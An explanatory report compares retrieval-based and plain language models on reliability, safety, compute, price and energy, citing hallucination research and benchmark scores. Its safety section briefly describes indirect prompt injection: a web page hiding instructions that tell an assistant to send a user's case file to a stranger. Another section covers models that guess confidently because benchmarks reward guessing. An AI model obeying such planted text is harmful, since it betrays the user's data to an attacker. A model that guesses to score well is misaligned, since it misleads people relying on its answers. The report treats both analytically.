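# Is retrieval worth its extra compute? Reliability and safety compared with plain generative models

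## The two kinds of system and the argument between them

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from what it learned in training, or it can first fetch relevant documents and use them to answer. In this report, a plain generative model is a language model that works the first way, and a retrieval-based system is a language model joined to a search step. Searching and reading usually take extra compute, meaning processor time and the money and electricity behind it. Defenders of retrieval hold that it leads to fewer errors, sources that a reader can check, and safer behaviour. Critics doubt that these benefits are large enough to justify the extra compute.

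### How a plain model answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, write as

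p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token. Whatever the model has learned sits in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards.

A paralegal might ask how many days a defendant has to answer a complaint in a United States federal court. The answer is ordinarily 21 days after service, but it was 20 until December 2009, and in California's state courts it is 30. Training text contains all three numbers in very similar sentences. If a plain generative model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "21", 0.06 to "20" and 0.03 to "30" after "The defendant has", it will usually produce the right number. Sometimes it will produce "20" in an equally smooth sentence, because no step looks up the rule. Always choosing the most likely token would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with a county court's local rule that appeared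 once in the training text, where the most likely number may itself be wrong.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. Their explanation starts from the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. A network can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a birthday that appears only once in the training text gives the network very little to learn from. They prove that, after its first stage of training, a model should err on arbitrary facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly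 once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The proof covers only models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. A model that abstained, answering "I don't know", often enough would escape it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and an abstention is worth zero, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

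On their analysis, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, regardless of the order in which it produces the words. Producing one word at a time is not the cause, and human speakers do that too.

### What a search step changes

Retrieval keeps the same generating procedure but gives it better input. Each token depends on the fetched documents as well as the preceding text: p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z), where z stands for the documents.

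To answer the paralegal's question, the software turns it into a query and searches a collection for the current text of Rule 12 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If it finds the passage, it places it in the prompt next to the question. Because the passage contains "21 days", the model then assigns nearly all the probability to "21". The system can also attach a link so the paralegal can open the rule. The answer could still be right even if the rule changed after the model's training ended.

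Retrieval also introduces new ways to fail. The search may return a practice guide from 2005, which gives 20 days, or a page about California's courts, which gives 30. Each is accurate for its own time or place, but neither answers the question. Even when the search succeeds, the model may answer from its own parameters instead. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tests for this in ATLAS, a retrieval-based model, by planting a false answer such as "Milan" in the text it reads. If the model answers "Milan", it is following the text. The paper reports that ATLAS sometimes followed the text and sometimes answered from its own parameters with high confidence.

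### Four designs

The commonest design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: search once, add the passages to the prompt, generate the answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), and another did the same for the question x, giving q(x). The system then ranked passages by

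p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

so that passages with numbers resembling the question's came first. A generator read each of the top passages together with the question, and the system weighted the possible answers y by how well their passages had ranked:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Most current versions drop the weighted sum and put all the passages into one prompt. This requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send a prompt can build such a system.

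RETRO, which DeepMind presented in 2021, builds retrieval into the network instead. Borgeaud and colleagues split text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, the system looks up similar passages in a database of up to two trillion tokens, and the network's inner layers draw on them while it generates the next chunk. The first chunk is generated without retrieval because there is no earlier text to search with. A lookup took about 10 milliseconds, and they call this overhead negligible compared with generating the tokens. Retrieval therefore doesn't have to take much extra compute. In RAG, most of the extra compute goes to making a large model read long passages, whereas RETRO uses a small side network to read them.

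In agentic search, the model runs its own searches, reads the results and searches again, often many times for one answer. An early example is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, a stretch of the current page and a summary of its progress, and replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote. Quoting saved an extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing stopped when the model ended it or reached a limit, set at 100 actions in the tests, and the model then wrote its answer from the saved extracts. For the paralegal's question, such a system could search again after finding that its first result was about California, which single-search RAG cannot do.

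The remaining design choice is whether to search a closed, curated collection or the live web, and it arises whatever the other three choices are. A law firm can restrict the search to current court rules that its own librarians maintain, giving up coverage for control over what the model reads. Other options fall in between. Developers who use Claude's web search can allow or block particular domains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research*. OpenAI offers some organisations a search over its own stored copies of web pages, a collection that is closed but not curated. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing or stale and can still contain malicious instructions.

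RETRO, WebGPT and the RAG of 2020 are old systems, and their scores are a poor guide to current products, in which web search is now common. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* lists web search as available on every plan, including free accounts, and to people who have not signed in. ChatGPT may search without being asked and send follow-up queries after the first results arrive. Anthropic added web search to Claude for subscribers in March 2025 and later opened it to everyone, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search to free Claude users* reported. The same assistant may therefore answer one question as a plain generative model and the next as a retrieval-based system, so the practical dispute is about how often it should search and how much it should read.

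### Reliability, and three things called safety

Reliability here means how often a system answers correctly or withholds an answer that would be wrong. A model that gets 70 questions in 100 right and abstains on the other 30 is therefore more reliable than one that gets 72 right and invents 28 answers, although the second scores higher on ordinary accuracy. The cleanest test of retrieval's effect is a matched comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without retrieval.

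Safety covers three things. The first is refusing harmful requests, such as one for help forging a court order. The second is resisting manipulation by third parties. For example, a web page about filing deadlines might contain hidden instructions for the assistant to send the user's case file to a stranger. This is called indirect prompt injection, and an attacker can't use this route against a model that fetches no documents. The third is letting people see what an answer is based on, so they can catch mistakes before acting on it.

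Much of the literature groups reliability and safety differently. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) places factuality under safety, together with robustness, privacy and transparency. That may suit a checklist for choosing software, but it would undermine the argument here, because any system with fewer factual errors would count as safer by definition, without any test of whether it refuses to help a forger or ignores a planted instruction.

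Good results on one of these properties are no evidence about the others. A system can state the 21-day deadline correctly and still obey the hidden text, or get the deadline wrong but link to the rule that exposes the error. Each property also needs its own test: factual questions for reliability, harmful requests for refusal, documents with hidden instructions for manipulation, and people following up citations for checking.

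### The case for paying more

The argument for retrieval has four premises.

1. With relevant documents in front of it, a model makes fewer errors.
2. A person can check the answer against its sources.
3. The system behaves more safely.
4. These gains are worth more than the extra compute.

The mechanism described above supports the first premise, as does some early evidence. Lewis and colleagues had human judges compare trivia clues written by RAG with clues written by the same kind of generator without retrieval. The judges rated RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain generator's in 7.1%.

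For the second, Nakano and colleagues point out that it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than to judge from scratch whether the claim is true. The paralegal can check a claim against one sentence of Rule 12 without knowing civil procedure.

The third premise rests largely on control. People can read and edit a document collection, which they cannot readily do with billions of parameters. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 world offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly with a copy of Wikipedia from the right year, but only 12% or 4% with the wrong year's copy, depending on which year's copy it used. Replacing the documents updated the answers without retraining. In DeepMind's announcement of RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues suggest intervening in the database to make the generated text safer. This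 was only a proposal, and it concerns what a model reads far more than what it will refuse.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Even if the first three are true, retrieval could still be a waste of compute on a pub-quiz question, where an error does no harm. The first premise alone might justify retrieval for a question about a filing deadline, where one error can lose the case.

### The case against

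The opposing argument can grant that retrieval sometimes helps. It runs as follows.

1. Plain models keep improving, so retrieval has fewer and fewer errors left to remove, while its cost recurs with every answer.
2. Fetched text brings errors and attacks of its own.
3. Most questions do not need documents.
4. So a system that searches as a matter of course spends most of its extra compute where it gains nothing, and the same compute would do more good elsewhere.

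*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gave an early sign of the first point, reporting significant gains from retrieval, particularly for smaller models. Developers can also build retrieved knowledge into the model so that it doesn't need to search when a user asks a question. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes training an added memory to reproduce the effect that retrieved evidence has on a teacher model that reads it. This works only for knowledge that someone retrieved beforehand, so it will not supply a more recent rule change.

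The builders of these systems openly acknowledge the second point. Lewis and colleagues concede that no outside source will ever be wholly factual or free of bias. Nakano and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which search replaced a harmless abstention with a falsehood. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, GPT-3 declined to comment, while WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations can also make such errors more persuasive because, as OpenAI noted when it announced WebGPT, they lend answers an air of authority. The figures for world leaders show a weakness as well as a strength, since a system that depends so heavily on its documents will be wrong whenever they are.

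Third, if errors cluster on facts that are rare in the training text, models already get most common facts right. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom err on facts like Einstein's birthday, and the federal deadline is probably also common enough. Other requests, such as rewriting a paragraph or counting the letters in a word, don't depend on a missing fact that a search could supply.

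Searching only when the model lacks the answer, as a defender might propose, requires the system to recognise when that is the case. Plain models have a poor record of doing so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so a system that searched only when the model reported uncertainty would have missed all three errors. One question put to one model proves little by itself, but guessing is to be expected from models whose tests give no credit for declining to answer.

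## What a retrieved answer costs in compute, money, energy and time

If a system cannot tell which questions need documents, it will search for documents for many that don't, and the resources used for each retrieved answer start to matter. Finding the documents usually takes little compute compared with having a large model read them, but the cost in dollars looks quite different from the compute used.

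### Finding the passages

Many systems first use a language model to rewrite the question as a search query. If the paralegal types "How long do we have to respond?", the model might produce "Rule 12 deadline to serve an answer". A small network called an encoder turns the query into numbers, and the search compares these with the passages' numbers. In some systems, another small model then reranks the candidate passages by reading each one alongside the question and scoring it, and only the best few go to the large model.

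*RAGMark* (2026), a framework for measuring RAG systems stage by stage, timed these steps on two Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The collection held 9.2 million Wikipedia passages, and versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. Encoding took about 7 milliseconds. Searching took about 7 milliseconds for one passage and 27 for five, and the two steps together stayed under 35 milliseconds for ten passages. Reranking ten passages added 24 milliseconds. By comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model took 148 milliseconds to answer a question without any passages.

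Searching this fast requires keeping the index in fast memory, which costs money even when nobody is asking questions. With 768 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, an index of 9.2 million passages takes up about 14 gigabytes, over a third of the memory on one of those GPUs.

Smaller collections are cheap to host. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) ran its database and application on two rented Amazon servers costing $0.09 and $0.05 an hour, or $3.36 a day together. That is a third of a cent per question at 1,000 questions a day, but 34 cents at ten a day, far more than the model would cost. Someone also has to encode the documents at the start and again whenever they change, and elaborate indexes make this slow. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, dropped an index that links documents in a graph because it took about 14 hours to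 build for each configuration and doubled search time without finding better passages.

Rewriting the question can take much longer than searching for documents. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* found that in a pipeline with fixed steps, retrieval took 0–5% of the total time and reranking took 0–2%. Writing the answer took 45–50%, and a language model took about as long to rewrite the query before the search started.

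### Reading the passages and writing the answer

The large model first reads the whole prompt, a stage that engineers call prefill, and then writes its answer. For each token it reads or writes, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 2N × (tokens read + tokens written)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Some large models use only part of their network at a time. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token.

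Suppose the paralegal's question is 100 tokens long and the answer is 400. A plain model processes 500 tokens, which takes about 70 trillion operations at that size. If the system adds five passages of 400 tokens each, the model processes 2,500 tokens, which takes about 350 trillion operations. Retrieval therefore multiplies the compute by five, whatever the model's size.

The approximation leaves out the search, the upkeep of the index, and attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The total compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so relating a token to each earlier one takes about 4 × 32 × 4,096 operations, or roughly half a million. The last token of a 2,500-token text therefore needs about 1.3 billion operations for attention, on top of the 16 billion that the approximation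 counts. At 100,000 tokens, attention would need more than 50 billion, and the approximation would be far too low.

*RAGMark* attributes the growth in reading time to attention, even on fairly short prompts. Its 8-billion-parameter model took 64 milliseconds to produce its first token with no passages, 185 with five and 322 with ten. This explanation seems doubtful because ten passages of average length total only about 2,900 tokens, and at that length attention is still a small share of the arithmetic. The second five passages also added only slightly more time than the first five (137 milliseconds against 121).

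Caching can reduce the computation that retrieval adds. An operator stores the intermediate results a model produces when it reads a document, then loads them the next time the same document comes up. Kang, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemLLM* with small models on eight sets of questions and documents. On a server, reading took 74.8% of the response time on average. Using stored results cut that share to 16.9%, and answers arrived 2.1 times faster.

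Those figures call for caution because Kang and colleagues are proposing storage hardware for this bottleneck, and their test questions make it severe. In one set, documents averaging over 4,000 tokens lead to answers of about four tokens. Writing a 400-token answer would take up far more of the time. The stored results also need a lot of space. For one of the Wikipedia-based collections, they would fill 4.7 terabytes even with a model of 360 million parameters. Storing results might be worthwhile for a law firm that keeps returning to the same court rules, but it doesn't help with a web page the system has never read.

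The formula also treats reading a token and writing one as equal work. Both take the same amount of arithmetic, but the hardware handles them differently. A GPU can read thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, so it uses each parameter many times after loading it from memory. When it writes, it has to load the parameters again for every new token. Reading is therefore faster per token, and providers charge less for it.

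### The same answer in dollars

Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of early October 2026, gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The plain answer then costs

100 × $0.000004 + 400 × $0.00002 = $0.0084

and the answer with five passages costs

2,100 × $0.000004 + 400 × $0.00002 = $0.0164

So five times the compute comes to slightly less than twice the price, because all the extra tokens are of the cheaper kind.

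Searching the live web usually adds a fee for each search. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and so does OpenAI, according to *Flagship models*, its price page as of November 2026. Both also bill for the text that the search returns. With Opus 5.5, one search costs $0.01 and the five passages it returns cost $0.008, which brings the total to $0.0264, a little over three times the price of the plain answer.

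The fee is the same whichever model reads the results, so it weighs most on cheap models. At those list prices, 1,000 answers of this kind would cost:

| Model (price per million input / output tokens) | No retrieval | Five passages | Five passages and a web search | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 / $5) | $2.10 | $4.10 | $14.10 | 6.7 times |
| GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 / $10) | $4.20 | $8.20 | $18.20 | 4.3 times |
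| Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 / $20) | $8.40 | $16.40 | $26.40 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) | $16.80 | $32.80 | $42.80 | 2.5 times |

Searching one's own files is cheaper. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches, plus $0.10 a day for each gigabyte stored beyond the first. On GPT-6.2 Sol, file search would cut the cost of 1,000 retrieved answers from $18.20 to $10.70, excluding storage.

The cost in this example depends heavily on its assumptions, and 400-token passages are rather short. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000. If the model reads five whole web pages, the answer costs about 6.8 cents on Opus 5.5, eight times the price of the plain answer. A single research paper would add 50 cents.

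Retrieval adds a smaller percentage to the cost when the output is long. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill this as output. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the plain answer costs 8.8 cents, and a search with five passages adds only 20%.

Retrieval can also cost more than expected because one call to a search tool may run several searches. In *Heads up*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes making 57 calls and expecting to pay $1.71. OpenAI charged $4.41 because it billed each internal search separately. This is one customer's account, and those prices no longer apply. For budgeting, the number of searches on the invoice is still a safer basis than the number of questions, which may be a poor guide to the cost.

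### Measured time and energy

List prices include profit and are a poor guide to electricity use. *RAGMark* measured energy directly by sampling GPU power draw while models answered questions one at a time. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the main GPU used 30 joules per question without retrieval, 87 with five passages and 158 with ten. The second GPU, which held part of the index, used another 22 joules with five passages and 36 with ten.

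The total of 194 joules would run a 10-watt light bulb for about 19 seconds. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs less than a thousandth of a cent. The GPUs' electricity is therefore a negligible part of what a customer pays for one answer, though it adds up for an operator with millions of users.

Energy use on the main GPU rose about fivefold with ten passages, but the number of tokens must have risen far more, because the questions are short. This fits the point about reading in parallel, that the 2N formula overstates the energy and time that extra reading takes in practice. Response time rose proportionally less than energy, from about 148 milliseconds to about 560 including the search.

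Much of that extra energy seems to have gone to reading passages that the model did not need. *RAGMark* scored answers by how far their wording overlapped with a reference answer, a crude measure of quality, and the scores levelled off after three passages. Going from five passages to ten still raised the main GPU's energy use by 80%. Reranking ten passages and keeping only the best cut that energy use from 158 joules to 76, with almost no change in the quality score. Also using a small model to delete unimportant words from the passages cut it to 53 joules, less than twice what the plain model used.

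Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, tested similar energy-saving techniques on a system built for real use, a document chatbot from a Dutch consultancy called the Software Improvement Group. They ran it with Llama 3.1 8B on a single machine with a consumer GPU. They compared nine variants with the original, running each ten times on about 2,600 questions, and used another language model to judge the answers. All the variants used retrieval, so the experiment measures how much energy a RAG system can save, not how much energy retrieval adds to a plain model.

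Two changes reduced energy use without reducing accuracy. Representing each passage with a list of 384 numbers instead of 1,024 cut energy use by 38% and response time by 51%. Requiring a closer match before a passage could go to the model cut energy use by 21%. Together, the two changes cut energy use by 47%.

The other energy savings reduced accuracy. Two indexes that search only part of the collection cut energy use by almost 60%, but accuracy fell by 22% with one and 32% with the other. When Guo and colleagues raised the matching requirement further, energy use halved and accuracy fell by 71%, presumably because the system discarded the passages that held the answers. Storing the results of earlier reading made no difference because the questions had so little in common that the system could reuse only about 1% of what it stored.

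They measured the whole machine, and in two of their variants the GPU used only 28% of the energy. The main processor, memory and background tasks used the rest. The 194 joules above covers only the GPU, so it is a minimum for that set-up, and the true figure could be considerably higher.

### When the model keeps searching

Agentic search multiplies all of this, because the model reads everything again after each new search. Suppose the question has q tokens, each search returns r tokens, and the model searches k times before answering. It then runs k + 1 times, with a longer prompt each time, and the total input is

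(k + 1)q + r × k(k + 1)/2

The input from search results grows roughly with the square of the number of searches, because the model rereads earlier results in each later round. With a 100-token question and ten searches that each return 2,000 tokens, the model reads only 20,100 different tokens, but its total input is 111,100 tokens. Anthropic bills for these repeated readings as input. On Opus 5.5, the input would cost 44 cents, the search fees 10 cents and the final 400-token answer just under a cent. The total of about 55 cents is 66 times the price of the plain answer, not counting the short search queries the model writes.

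Caching greatly reduces the cost because each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store prompt text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. With caching, the same ten searches would cost about 23 cents, nearly half of it search fees. Caching also reduces computation, since the model does most of the processing for each passage only once.

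A "deep research" mode runs the same loop for longer and then writes a report. If it made 50 searches, read one average web page after each and wrote a 5,000-token report, it would cost roughly $1.84 with caching and over $13 without, at the same prices. Any reasoning the model wrote along the way would add to that. These estimates use list prices and assumed lengths, and actual products may read much more or much less.

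Levy and colleagues measured response times in a small test of four complete RAG systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They ran 43 questions three times. The simplest system took 0.7 seconds on average, and a standard one took 5.3 seconds. Two agentic systems, which checked and revised their answers in up to three rounds, took 12.3 and 14.2 seconds. The agentic systems called the language model 10 to 15 times per question.

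The extra time improved the results, up to a point. Levy and colleagues scored faithfulness, meaning how far the fetched documents support the claims in an answer, from 0 to 1. The simplest system scored 0.52, the standard one 0.74 and the two agentic ones 0.91 and 0.92. Moving from the standard system to the faster agentic one added 7 seconds and raised the score considerably. The slower agentic one took 2 seconds more, but its score differed too little from the faster one's to rule out chance with only 43 questions. A faithful answer can still be wrong if the document is wrong. On three other sets of questions, with collections of 100,000 to 200,000 documents, lighter systems reached similar quality 10 to 20 times faster.

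The number of model calls is a poor guide to cost because calls vary widely in length. *GANDR* (2026) drafts an answer to a legal question, breaks it into separate claims and checks each with its own call. With GPT-5.4, this took about 13 calls per question, compared with one for a simpler system. But the estimated cost for 185 questions rose only from $3.10 to $10.30, or from under 2 cents to under 6 cents per question, which is a very small increase for a law firm.

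Energy use is harder to estimate. An agentic answer would take about 2,000 to 3,000 joules, or 0.5 to 0.8 watt-hours, if each of 10 to 15 calls used as much energy as a ten-passage answer did in *RAGMark*. This estimate is for a small model answering one person at a time. Commercial assistants run far larger models, which use more energy, but they also serve many users at once on the same hardware, which reduces the energy used per answer. Monitoring an agent's searches for signs of attack would add compute.

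### Cheaper tokens, longer searches

Token prices have fallen quickly for some models. The price of Anthropic's Opus models has dropped by 73% since Claude Opus 4, which is still listed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. But Haiku 4.5, the cheap model in the table above, costs a quarter more per token than Haiku 3.5 did.

Search fees haven't fallen with token prices. Anthropic charged the same $10 per 1,000 searches when Haiku 3.5 was its budget model. In the paralegal example, with one search and five passages, the fee would have been 14% of the total at Opus 4's prices and is 38% at Opus 5.5's. If tokens keep getting cheaper and the fee doesn't change, the price of a simple retrieved answer will approach the price of the search.

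Systems that once searched a single time now search repeatedly, which can quickly cancel out the savings from lower prices. The single-search answer would have cost about 7 cents at Opus 4's prices and costs under 3 cents on Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 searches four times, the answer costs about 9 cents, even with caching.

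## How reliable a model is when it answers from memory

Whether retrieval is worth those extra cents depends first on how often a model is wrong without it. Current models hold far more facts in memory than models from a year ago, but some still guess when they don't have the answer, and some facts can't be in a model's memory.

### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai and colleagues link a model's errors on arbitrary facts to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. Even a model that remembered everything it read would make such errors, because some facts never appeared in the text. Counting the facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those mentions are the only one for that person. If we kept collecting text from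 the same sources, roughly 20% of the new mentions would be for people whose birthdays hadn't come up before. A model has no information about those birthdays, so if it names a date it will almost certainly be wrong.

Their theorem gives a lower limit that holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, so the model should get at least 19% wrong, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, which puts the lower limit below zero and makes it uninformative.

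Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Training on text pushes a model towards a similar match, because probabilities that are too high or too low fit the text worse. A well-calibrated model will sometimes make up a birthday for a person it knows nothing about, since the text contains many people's birthdays. To avoid this error, the model has to depart from the patterns in the text, which makes the calibration gap δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would imitate human writing very poorly.

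Some errors don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so its input doesn't show every letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, though later training removes some of them.

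### Facts that change after training

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but such errors matter a great deal for court deadlines. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used an even narrower definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, that definition covers any statement that the source of the training text could contain, whether or not it is true. A model trained in 2008 would have given 20 days as the time a federal defendant has to answer a complaint. By that definition, the same answer would still not have been a hallucination in 2010, even though it could have lost someone a case by then.

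Outdated facts are also harder for a model to flag as uncertain than facts it never learned. The old deadline would have appeared many times in the training text, so the model would give "20" a high probability, and text written before the amendment couldn't correct it. A model that takes its training cutoff into account can hedge about things that change often, such as prices and office-holders. But procedural deadlines change so rarely that a warning on every one would soon lose its value.

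### Why guessing pays

The usual tests give a model no credit for saying it is unsure. Suppose the paralegal asks about a county court's local rule, and the model gives "14 days" a 40% chance of being right, with every other number less likely. At one point per correct answer, a model that guesses on 100 such questions scores about 40 points and states about 60 false deadlines, while a model that answers "I don't know" scores nothing. This scoring also favors guessing by a retrieval-based system when its search finds nothing useful, so Kalai and colleagues warn that search will not eliminate guessing.

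They propose taking off points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some level t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t). That comes to one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) With a three-point penalty, the 40% guess is worth 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points, and the model does better to abstain. Some human exams work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT.

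Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers and abstains correctly at every stated threshold. They want the penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside them. On 22 April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of them had written the original paper at OpenAI. A day later, new test results showed that OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 still guessed often.

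### Reading a hallucination rate of 86%

Those results came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate can't be the share of all answers that were false, because 57% right and 86% wrong would add up to 143%.

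*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests a model's memory by giving it no documents or tools. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

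A second model then sorts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

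hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate therefore leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. These were made up of false answers to about 37% of all the questions (86% of 43%), and partial answers or none to the other 6%. That 37% is far below 86%, but it is still a lot for a model instructed to abstain when unsure.

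The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives fewer false answers. Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5, so it gave false answers to about 49% of the questions. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 37%, yet its hallucination rate was five points higher because the number of questions it didn't answer correctly fell by a larger proportion than the number of false answers.

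The net score is easier to interpret. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the formula above. Its weakness is that declining to answer scores zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth when the benchmark came out in November 2025. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

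### Current scores

Scores have risen a lot since then. As of early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions, lists a net score of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the old version. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than it looks.

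Two figures in each row of the table below are published, and the others follow from the definitions. All figures except those in the last two columns are percentages of the questions.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
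| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but it gives more than four times as many false answers as Carbon. Which of them is more reliable depends on the penalty for a false answer. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point, and Carbon scores higher if it is more. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, Carbon would score just under 20 points per 100 questions and Fable about −130, far worse than a model that never answered. The nine-point penalty seems more appropriate for questions about filing deadlines. However, Artificial Analysis didn't tell the models about any such penalty, and Fable might abstain more often if it did.

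Caution can also mean fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the private and published questions was only 0.2 points. The company also counts the benchmark towards its widely quoted overall index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that guesses wildly now scores somewhat lower on a prominent ranking, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

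These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they used leading models' results to make sure the set was hard. The error rate on common facts, such as the federal deadline, should be far lower. The benchmark is also a weak test of facts that change. In the original set, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned something that first became public in 2025, so the scores mostly reflect how accurately models answer questions about specialised facts that have been available for years.

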